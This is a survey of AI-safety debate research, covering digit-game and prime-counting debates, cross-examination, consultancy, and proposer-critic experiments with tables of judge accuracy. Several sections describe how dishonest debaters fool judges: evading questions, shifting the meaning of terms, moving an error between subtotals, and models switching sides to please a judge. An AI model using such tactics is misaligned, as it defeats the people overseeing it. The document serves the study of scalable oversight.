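*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* comes closer, with a rebuilt version of the digit game. The judge sees 4 of the 36 cells in an image and keeps training on the debates themselves, so it can adapt to cells that an opponent has chosen. The first debater names whichever digit will do best with the judge, and the second tries to lower that digit's score, but neither is told to lie. The setups differ in whether and when the second debater names a digit of its own. The table gives results on MNIST for debates in which each debater chooses two cells in a single turn.

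| When the second debater names a digit | First debater correct, judge can't see the named digits | Judge correct, judge can't see the named digits | First debater correct, judge sees the named digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| Before any cells are shown | 93.8% | 58.4% | 94.0% |
| After all cells are shown | 88.1% | 87.8% | 94.1% |

The 58.4% is about what a judge achieves on random cells. The second debater hears the first one's digit before choosing, and if that digit is too strong to beat, its best option is to name the same one. Their scores then cancel out regardless of what the judge sees, so neither debater has a reason to show useful cells. Letting debaters agree is one of the attractions of free-choice debate, but its drawback here is that the judge gets worse evidence. The answer a user would get doesn't suffer, since the first debater is still right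 93.8% of the time.

The write-up recommends that the second debater name its digit last. That debater must still offer an answer but can't cancel the contest in advance. Naming late helps whichever debater is attacking, so the recommendation is compatible with the 2018 result, where naming late helped the liar. The advantage is good only if the attacked answer is false, and a designer who doesn't know the truth can't tell which debater should have it.

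Once the judge could see the named digits, the three rules scored within a point of each other, and none beat the 94.4% scored by a single debater arguing unopposed. But the first debater commits to an answer at the start under all three rules, so these results don't measure how much a liar would gain from being able to change its answer.

### Holding Alice to her subtotals

The digit game has one answer and no chain of reasoning, but counting primes shows how commitment affects intermediate steps. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Under the bisection method that Irving and colleagues describe, she has to keep splitting whichever range Bob disputes, as she did with the primes up to 16.

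| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 26 | 25 | 15 up to 50, 11 above |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 10 | 7 up to 75, 4 above |
| 51 to 75 | 7 | 6 | 4 up to 63, 3 above |
| 51 to 63 | 4 | 3 | 2 up to 57, 2 above |
| 51 to 57 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 54, 1 above |
| 55 to 57 | 1 | 0 | 0 up to 56, and 57 itself |

Alice ends up claiming that 57 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 19, and Bob wins. In every row, her count is one too high. Her two parts have to add up to the count she has already given, so at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob can always follow the error into a smaller range. A judge could check a hundred numbers without a debate, but the same method needs only 40 splits for a range of about a trillion numbers.

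Now suppose that Alice must keep her answer of 26 but not her subtotals. When Bob disputes her count of 11 primes in the upper half, she correctly says it has 10 and claims that the lower half has 16. When Bob turns to the lower half, she correctly says it has 15 and moves the extra prime back to the upper half. Her total stays at 26 throughout, but the extra prime is always in the half Bob isn't examining.

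Alice's initial answer gives Bob something to attack, but he can only find the mistake if she is also committed to each subtotal. He also has to know which half contains the mistake, and in longer arguments he may not.

### When each lie needs another

Even in ordinary language, what a debater says early on can limit what it can say later. Kovařík and Carey expect an exchange to end when a debater makes a claim that conflicts with its answer or with a commitment it made in an earlier argument, or that is specific enough for the judge to check. They think such commitments are critical to debate because a debater who is describing the world as it is should find it easier to stay consistent.

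Irving and colleagues give an example from a website they built to test debate between people. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may show the judge a single pixel. Alice, who is honest, says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has said that the picture shows a dog, so he can't agree. He says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob's answer forced him to explain the eye, and his explanation commits him to green where there isn't any, so Alice can reveal a pixel there.

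Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game if the players knew how to play, but they only played it informally. The honest player also benefits because a pixel can settle any dispute, and most questions have no equivalent.

The judge also has to count a refuted argument heavily against the debater who made it. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if the opponent refutes one of its arguments, even if it has made others. A judge may be reluctant to do this when the refuted argument was minor and a more appealing one has not been refuted. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece. A debater could then offer weak evidence without penalty as long as it doesn't overstate its confidence.

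### Evasion in free-text debates

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which human experts stood in for AI debaters. An honest debater defended the right answer to a question, and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. The questions couldn't be settled by pointing to a pixel. Most came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The aim was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

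In the first debates, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. These debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters. The dishonest debaters stuck to the answers they had to defend, but avoided losing by never letting the debate focus on the weak part of their case.

In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand "varying" and asked a question in return. Other dishonest debaters ignored questions or said they were too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and each side often ended up repeating its most persuasive point.

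Barnes and colleagues chose to look for failures and fix them quickly instead of measuring how often each format worked. So their account shows that evasion happens and how it works, but not how often it decides a debate. The debaters were people, and a trained model might be better or worse at evading. Still, their account is fairly strong evidence that committing to an answer isn't enough to prevent evasion, since every dishonest debater had committed to one.

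### Rules for the supporting claims

Barnes and colleagues responded by making debaters break their arguments into claims. In each round, both debaters support their positions at the same time with two to four claims each. A position and its claims can total at most 250 characters. Each debater then objects to particular claims in the other's argument, or to the way they fit together.

A debater can concede or challenge an objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. A debater who challenges an objection must be willing to let the whole debate depend on it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. Rounds continue until no challenged objections remain or the debate reaches a fixed depth. The judge then decides the final, narrow dispute, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

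These rules are more lenient about reasons than about answers. A debater can concede a mistake in a supporting claim and continue, whereas Alice lost the vacation debate for changing her destination. Conceding still puts the debater at a disadvantage, because the concession stays in the argument and the opponent can build on it.

Somebody also has to decide which objection the next round will be about, and a judge who doesn't understand the subject would be guessing. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose, as the hardest test of the rules. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes describes an alternative in which a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this because it will win the points back when the debate reaches that mistake, while a dishonest debater who keeps steering towards mistakes that don't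 exist loses points each time.

### What "between" means

Shorter claims caused a new problem, because 250 characters don't leave much room to define terms. Barnes and colleagues illustrate it with a prime-counting debate. The dishonest debater says there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8, and then has to defend the claim that there are 5 up to 10, when there are 4. To reach 5, the debater can claim 3 primes up to 5 and another 2 "between 5 and 10", which is right only if the second count includes 5 again.

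The first of these counts is correct, since 2, 3 and 5 are prime. The second depends on what "between" means. If it includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, so the claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice and the total doesn't follow. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but 7 is the only prime in the range, so the claim is false. A debater who never says which meaning is intended can use the first when the opponent attacks the count and the second when the opponent attacks the addition.

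The same thing happened in the physics debates. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

| What "the iceberg" means | "It displaces more water" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | True | Doesn't follow |
| The ice and the air inside it | False | Would follow |

The honest debater could explain this to the judge, but the explanation uses up scarce characters and is hard to follow for someone new to the subject. Barnes and colleagues say explaining this sometimes worked, but not reliably. Making vague debaters lose isn't an option either, because honest debaters also have to be vague when space is short.

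Asking a debater which meaning it intends settles a single ambiguity, but it doesn't help when the thing in dispute is too large to describe in full. In a debate about a long computation, for example, bisection would have the dishonest debater state what is in the computer's memory at the start, halfway through and at the end, and the honest debater would say which half contains the error. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, each description fits a huge number of possible contents. The halfway description can then have one meaning that fits the first half and another that fits the second, but none that fits both.

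### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Barnes told Filan that she considered having debaters write down everything they mean in advance, by listing every claim they might need and using only claims from the list. She gave up on this because an opponent can take the debate in too many directions for even an honest debater to prepare for all of them.

Barnes and colleagues adopted cross-examination as their solution. A debater may question a copy of its opponent saved at the moment the opponent wrote the claim, with no record of what happened afterward. This is possible with software but not with people. If Bob asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air, the copy can't choose the convenient meaning, because it has no information about whether Bob will attack the claim about displacement or the step from that claim to the spill.

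If the copy says it means the ice alone, Bob attacks the step to the spill. If it says it means the ice and the air, Bob attacks the claim about displacement, since the air escapes and doesn't sink. If it refuses to answer, Bob can show the judge the refusal. Answering at random is risky because Bob may question about ten fresh copies and choose which answer to show. If each meaning comes up half the time, the chance that ten copies all give the same one is 1 in 512.

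This questioning has much the same effect as a complete list of claims, but a debater only has to spell out what the opponent asks about. The questions and answers stay outside the main debate, so the judge only spends time on them if a debater quotes them. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, questioning extends the problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. NEXP is believed to be much larger and includes problems whose solutions may be too long for anyone to write out.

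Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seems to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they give no success rates. They couldn't copy their human debaters, so they used substitutes. In one, if a debater gives a surprising answer about an earlier claim, the players go back to that claim, fix the answer and replay the debate from there. This requires both players to act in good faith, which a dishonest AI debater wouldn't do.

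The method also depends on whether the honest debater can predict how the copy will answer. Barnes and colleagues expect that it can if both debaters are the same model with access to the same internal computations. Two separately trained systems might be less able to predict each other's answers.

A copy that is asked whether a claim is true might still evade the question by saying it is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues argue that the debater shouldn't then be able to rely on that claim, because the opponent can quote the answer. They expect that if a dishonest strategy defeats cross-examination, it will probably combine evasion and inconsistency.

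They also have a deeper worry about training, which is that the debate game may have no equilibrium. That would be a serious problem, because the hope that debate makes systems honest is about what they do at equilibrium. A dishonest debater benefits if its answers are unpredictable to its opponent but consistent across its own copies. However, the opponent is the same model, so it can predict whatever the copies would agree on. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates can't coordinate in secret and lose if they play different moves.

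### Separate rules for answers and reasons

A debater who commits to an answer can still change the reasons for it. Alice can say 26 throughout while changing where she claims the extra prime is, and a physics debater can defend the same answer about the water level with two different icebergs. Holding debaters to their claims doesn't hold them to an answer either. In the digit game, nobody could take back or misreport a pixel, yet the liar won far more often when it didn't have to name a digit first. A designer therefore needs one rule that holds debaters to their answers and another that holds them to their supporting claims.

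The second rule can be informal. In a progress update from autumn 2023, Anthropic describes debates with no imposed structure, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and learns from training which habits of argument lead to accurate decisions. This judge might learn to penalise a debater whose meaning shifts. Anthropic expects this approach to be less brittle than a debate that depends on a single disputed point, but says that some questions would take an extreme amount of work to resolve and others would perhaps be impossible. The judge would have to notice for itself that a prime had moved from one half to the other, which is easy after two splits but much harder in an argument with thousands of claims.

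## When the answer is assigned and not chosen

A rule that holds debaters to their answers works no matter who picked the answers. In most debate experiments, the researchers assign them. They take a question with a known right answer, add a wrong one, and tell each debater which to defend.

Assigning the debaters different answers guarantees a disagreement, whereas in the rebuilt digit game they could avoid a contest by naming the same answer. Because the researchers know which debater has the right answer, they can also count how often the judge picks it. They can then repeat a debate with the sides swapped to see whether a debater won by arguing well or by being assigned the easier side.

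However, only the test questions have a known answer. If a designer assigns two answers to a question nobody can settle, both may be wrong.

### Yes and no as roles

In the computer science theory of debate, each player's role determines which answer it argues for. For example, the question might be whether there is a whole number $x$ from 1 to 3 such that $x \times y$ is even for every whole number $y$ from 1 to 3. One player argues yes and picks $x$. The other argues no and picks $y$ after seeing $x$. The judge checks whether $x \times y$ is even. The yes player can pick 2 and win whatever the no player picks, so the answer is yes.

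If the game uses $x + y$ instead of $x \times y$, the no player can find a $y$ that makes the sum odd whichever $x$ the yes player picks, so the answer is no. In both games, the judge checks one of the nine pairs of numbers, and the winner's role gives the answer.

Logicians call "there is" and "for every" quantifiers, and write the first question as $\exists x\, \forall y$. The player arguing yes makes the choice after each "there is", and the player arguing no makes the choice after each "for every". Harder questions alternate between the two quantifiers many times, such as whether White has a move such that, for every reply, White has another move, and so on until White wins. Irving and colleagues use this correspondence to show that debate between perfect players can solve any problem in PSPACE, although the judge only checks how the game ends.

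On this reading, the yes player doesn't need to believe the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the yes player still has to pick an $x$ and lose, because the judge learns the answer from that loss. The designer can therefore assign the roles without knowing the answer.

Assigning answers works best for yes-or-no questions. "Where should I go on vacation?" has no yes side to assign. A designer could instead ask whether any destination survives every objection, but then the yes player's first move is to name a destination, so that player alone still chooses an answer.

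### Stories the judge can't read

The theory assumes perfect players, so researchers have to test separately whether debates with assigned answers help real judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University used 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a hard reading-comprehension dataset, and concerned science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which made up at most 1.8% of an average story per round.

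After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. If that probability was 80%, one more round had to raise it to about 83% to make up for the penalty. The penalty kept judges from waiting until the debaters had quoted the whole story.

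Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who has a 50% chance of being assigned the right answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, and the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to widen the gap, because more skilled people should miss fewer arguments in debates and obscure evidence more often in consultancies. However, when they replaced the human experts with OpenAI's GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy.

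Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find one with AI debaters. They also used QuALITY stories, but had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and submit the one that a model rated most persuasive. Each debater could write 150 words per round and a consultant 300, so the judge read the same amount either way.

| Experts and judges | Judge with no help | Consultancy | Debate |
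|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | Not run | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by an AI model (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also used the assigned sides to give each debater two Elo ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong answers. On this scale, which is also used in chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it had the right answer. Judges therefore became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, whereas they became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. If the debaters had chosen their own answers, they would have defended fewer wrong ones, and the researchers would have learned less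 about how well a persuasive model can defend a wrong answer.

### Training on both sides

Unlike these experiments, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained the debaters on the judge's decisions. A small model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories. It wrote alternative speeches for the same side of a question and learned to favour those that left the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, more confident in that side. This training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such gain.

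One of their debates is about why a family is travelling through space. One debater, assigned the answer that they are missionaries, quotes a character who says they can have all the babies they want, and claims this confirms a religious mission. The other, assigned the answer that they want to make money, quotes a grandfather boasting about a hundred million dollars. Each then accuses the other of misreading the passage it quoted, and both are partly right, since neither passage gives a reason for the trip.

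Arnesen and colleagues tested how much rebuttal adds to debate. In what they call double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's case. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of the benefit of a second debater came from having somebody argue for the other answer rather than from rebuttal. That is good evidence for giving the judge two answers, at least with debaters this weak. Stronger models might get more out of rebuttal, and judges of double consultancy didn't become more accurate as the consultants became more skilled.

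The model was never rewarded for picking the right answer, so someone who asks it why the family is travelling has no particular reason to expect a better reply than before. To benefit from the training, they would have to run a debate and ask the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on maths problems in 2026, they stopped assigning sides and let the model write its own solutions.

### Judges who can see everything

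Hiding the story from the judge gives debaters an advantage that is easy to understand but rather artificial. An AI system that knows more than its judge may have read the same material and reason better about it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and general knowledge, and questions about images, where the judge sees everything the debaters see. The experiments used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and either the same model or a weaker one as the judge.

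Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but it didn't always beat having the judge answer alone. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than alone, though not as well as when they read the text themselves. When there was no hidden text, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and both the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

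These models are now old, but Carro, Mester and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They assigned true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments to two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it only explored the technology. Each judge picked a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

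| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Among people who talked to a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate looks large partly because the judges started below chance. Carro and colleagues had chosen people so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Even if the debate had left everyone guessing, accuracy would have risen to about 50%.

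Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information, and less when it has to overturn a belief. When they instructed the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold a false belief about the general topic, it picked the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. After reading a case for each side, the judge apparently found more support for what it already thought.

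The researchers also had trouble keeping the debaters in disagreement. Developers train these models to be truthful, so a debater assigned a false statement might use an ambiguity in its wording to argue for something close to the true one. The researchers therefore required every argument to follow from a general position as well, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

### A consultant who is wrong half the time

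A debater that would switch sides if the rules allowed it is arguing for an answer it doesn't endorse. When debaters choose their answers, the judge can treat their choices as evidence. Assignment removes that evidence, because someone has to defend each answer whether or not they believe it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 88% of Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text questions correctly when they asked it directly, but under assignment the judge doesn't see which answer it would have chosen.

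Assigning the answer matters most in consultancy, where it makes the only expert argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this deliberately to model a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a model may learn to sound right to people who can't check it. They also wanted to match the even odds in their debates. They acknowledge that a model trained on ratings may be right more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues say that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the assigned answer is wrong half the time, so beating it is only modest evidence for debate.

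*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes letting the consultant choose which answer to argue for, even if the consultant may be trying to deceive the judge. The consultant is trained to be as convincing as possible, and after training, people use the answer it picks. If the right answer is easier to argue for, a consultant trained only to convince will pick it.

Let $c_c$ be the chance that the best case for the correct answer convinces the judge, and $c_i$ the same for the incorrect answer. In assigned consultancy, the judge is right with probability

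$$\frac{c_c + (1 - c_i)}{2}.$$

Suppose $c_c$ is 80% and $c_i$ is 60%. Under assigned consultancy, the judge is then right only 60% of the time, but an open consultant that knows both figures always picks the correct answer. If the two figures are swapped, the judge is right 40% of the time under assigned consultancy, and the open consultant never picks the correct answer. When the consultant can choose, even a small difference between the two figures therefore determines whether its answer is always right or always wrong.

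Khan, replying to Roger, doubts that truth has this advantage when nobody argues the other side. He says he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept it. In a debate the judge sees both and can accept only one. So $c_c$ and $c_i$ depend on whether an opponent replies, as well as on the answers themselves, and a wrong answer that convinces 80% of judges unopposed may convince far fewer after a reply.

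Roger has another objection to assigning answers, which also applies to debate. Suppose settling a question takes a long calculation whose result nobody can predict. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to work through it in front of the judge, because half the time the result will favour the opponent. A consultant that may choose its answer can do the calculation first and then argue for the result.

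### When the chosen answer is wrong

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, picks an answer and the other has to oppose it. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then went back to existing debates and labelled as the protagonist whichever debater had been assigned Gemini's answer. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultations in which the assigned answer matched Gemini's.

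In open consultancy, the judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge agreed with right answers slightly less often but was much better at noticing wrong ones.

Whether this raises overall accuracy depends on how often the protagonist is wrong. On the hidden-text questions, where Gemini was right 88% of the time, a judge who agreed with every answer would score 88%, and a sceptical judge who accepted 90% of right answers and rejected half of the wrong ones would score about 85%. On the image questions, where Gemini was right 71% of the time, the agreeable judge would score 71% and the sceptical one about 78%. These judges are hypothetical, but in the real experiment open consultancy also had the higher accuracy on hidden-text questions and not on image questions, at least with the strongest judge.

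For training, the sceptical judge is better in both cases. The agreeable judge rewards a model equally for right and wrong answers, so training doesn't push the model to correct its mistakes. With the sceptical judge, the model wins 90% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, so right answers are rewarded more often. This is the strongest result in favour of debate from any of these experiments, and it comes from looking at chosen answers separately from assigned ones.

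This result is still indirect, because no debater in the experiment chose its answer, and each argued under the same instructions as in an assigned debate. The protagonist argued for the answer Gemini gave when it wasn't trying to persuade anyone, and Gemini might pick a different one if it were trying to win. Roger makes this point in a comment on the forum post for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, asking whether arguing for what it believes is the best strategy for a model trained to convince.

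### Arguing against one's own answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied which answers models choose to defend and how well they defend answers they would reject. They used questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist must decide whether to keep working on an invention after learning that the military will probably use it for mass destruction.

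The researchers measured what each model believed by asking it each question five times and taking its most common answer. They then reworded the question to see whether the answer stayed the same. They kept the 145 of 300 questions on which all four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, were consistent. They call this a relatively weak measure of belief, but it does identify the answer a model gives when it isn't trying to convince anyone.

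Next, they asked the models which side they wanted to defend before a judge whose described personality clashed with their own answer. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when the judge wasn't described. So even before any training, these models didn't reliably choose the answer they would otherwise give. If debaters could choose their side, their choice would show which answer they expect to win with, and that may depend on who is judging.

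A neutral Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, and each of the four models argued both for and against its own earlier answer. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for it. But when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, without being told which side the model favoured, it rated those against the model's own answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Those arguments also attacked the opponent more.

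Carro and colleagues think the difference in persuasiveness supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest that the odd result on quality might resemble how people lie, since human lies take more effort and tend to be longer and more elaborate, but they doubt that the comparison applies to AI systems.

A simpler explanation is that a model arguing for its own answer may usually have been arguing for the judge's answer too. The judge seems to have had opinions of its own, since it picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, no matter which models were debating. If the debaters and the judge tended to agree about the dilemmas, as language models often do, a model defending its own answer could win with a worse argument, and better-written arguments for the unpopular side could still lose. The experiment can't separate the effect of a debater's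 belief from the effect of having the easier side.

### What an assigned debate can predict

Defenders of assigned debate can accept most of this and say that assigned debate is only a test, not a way to train systems. As Irving and colleagues reasoned about their digit game, if honesty wins when it is assigned, a debater that is free to choose its answer will learn to be honest.

This fits Kovařík and Carey's model, where an assigned debate measures $v(a,b)$ for one pair of answers, while a free-choice debate lets each debater search the whole table. But inferring the results of free-choice debates from assigned ones depends on details that the experiments don't report. For example, we could start from the 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues measured and assume that a fully trained debater always picks whichever of the two answers wins more often.

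| How the truth's wins are spread over the questions | Average judge accuracy | Trained debater picks the truth |
|---|---|---|
| It wins 84% of debates on every question | 84% | On 100% of questions |
| It always wins on 84% of questions and always loses on the rest | 84% | On 84% of questions |
| It always wins on 68% of questions and wins just under half of debates on the rest | 84% | On 68% of questions |

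The same average is therefore consistent with a system that is always right or one that is wrong on nearly a third of questions. To tell which it is, researchers would have to repeat each debate many times and report how often the true answer wins on each question. The judge in the 2025 experiment was consistent, which is some reason to think that wins and losses cluster by question, but it was a single AI judge deciding questions without right answers.

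A debater that is free to choose may also find a more convincing wrong answer than the one researchers would assign. Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues assigned the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting, which is a fairly hard test, while Kenton and colleagues picked a wrong answer at random. On an open question, a debater could search all the wrong answers for the one its judge is most likely to accept, as the liar in the original digit game could with its nine false digits. Carro and colleagues say the fixed statements in their 2026 study test how robust debate is on average, not in the worst case.

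A debater assigned the wrong answer may also be bad at defending it because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, developers had trained the models to be honest. Arnesen and colleagues partly address this concern. They rewarded their model for defending wrong answers as well as right ones, and the judge still became more accurate. But their model was small and could argue only about stories it had been given.

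Kenton and colleagues suggest trying a version of debate in which both debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Training debaters in that version would show directly which answers they choose when they are rewarded only for winning.

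## When one debater answers and the other only criticises

In proposer-critic debate, only one system, the proposer, gives an answer. The other, the critic, says whether that answer is right and why. The basic argument for this design is that people will eventually use the proposer's answer, so a second answer is useful only if it helps the judge assess the first.

### Refuting an answer and replacing it

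How much a refutation achieves depends on how many answers are possible. If there are exactly two and one must be right, refuting one establishes the other. With ten equally likely answers, refuting one raises each of the other nine from a 10% chance of being right to about 11%. Some questions have no fixed list of answers. If someone asks for a computer program, showing that one program fails gives almost no information about what a working one looks like.

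"Not Bali" doesn't tell the traveller where to go, but a designer training the system doesn't need to know that. Once Alice has answered "Bali", the designer only has to decide whether to reward her. Whether Bali is right is a yes-or-no question, however many destinations there are, and a critic can settle it without having a destination in mind.

If the other debater only criticises, Alice learns from the training signal that she was wrong but not what she should have said. She has to find the right answer by trying others, and criticism alone won't lead her to it if she never tries it. The critic also can't always avoid giving an answer. When a question asks for the best of something, the obvious objection may be to name a better candidate.

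### Asking for the middle of a computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a simple game in which only one debater has to produce anything substantial. "Doubly-efficient" means that an honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, while the judge does far less.

The game applies the bisection from the prime-counting debates to a computer program. Alice says the program outputs "yes" on a certain input, and Bob disputes this. She states what the memory contains halfway through the run, and Bob replies with one bit indicating which half contains the error. They repeat this on that half until only a single step is left for the judge to check.

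Suppose, for example, that the memory holds one number. At each step, the program halves the number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. The number starts at 7 and is 40 after eight steps, but Alice says it is 20.

| Steps in dispute | Alice's number in the middle | True number | Where Bob says the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 17 after step 4 | 17 | Second half |
| 5 to 8 | 13 after step 6 | 26 | First half |
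| 5 to 6 | 26 after step 5 | 52 | First half |

Alice is now claiming that step 5 turns 17 into 26. The judge triples 17, adds 1 and gets 52, so Bob wins. He has sent three bits and hasn't mentioned 40 or any other number.

But Bob had to do the computation himself to play this well. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, an honest Bob runs the program to see which half contains the error, and his total work is proportional to the length of the whole run. He could have told the judge the right answer, but the rules don't require him to, so the judge has only one answer to read.

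A similar game works when the steps depend on human opinion. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She estimates a 75% probability that a human rater would call a certain study clearly flawed. Bob stops the debate there, without having to give his own estimate. Human raters then judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins.

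Brown-Cohen and colleagues also keep using the critic after training. People trust Alice's output only as long as Bob, the critic, doesn't object, whereas in the original proposal the trained system could answer alone. A permanent critic is useful to someone who already has an answer and wants to know whether to rely on it, and the critic doesn't need to give its own answer to help with that.

### A critic that may agree

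Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this design with language models. The proposer writes a solution. The critic reads it and declares whether it agrees, before either side makes a speech. The two argue for two rounds, speaking simultaneously, and neither may switch positions. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Both debaters can win or both can lose, so the game isn't zero-sum.

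The tasks were 976 programming problems from the CodeContests+ benchmark and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Both kinds of task have a huge number of possible answers, so a critic can reject one solution without implying another. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The comparison condition was open consultancy with the same proposer.

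Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy flatters a judge who always says the same thing. If 70% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts all of them, it is right 70% of the time but useless. F1 is calculated separately for the solutions that are correct and those that are incorrect. For each group,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of solutions the judge put in the group that belong there, and $R$ is the share of solutions belonging there that the judge put in it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge who accepts everything gets 82% for correct solutions and 0% for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 41%.

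| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
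| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are not statistically significant. Part of the gain for the larger Qwen pair comes from the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better under consultancy and the gain from adding a critic fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler instructions, so those gains might shrink too.

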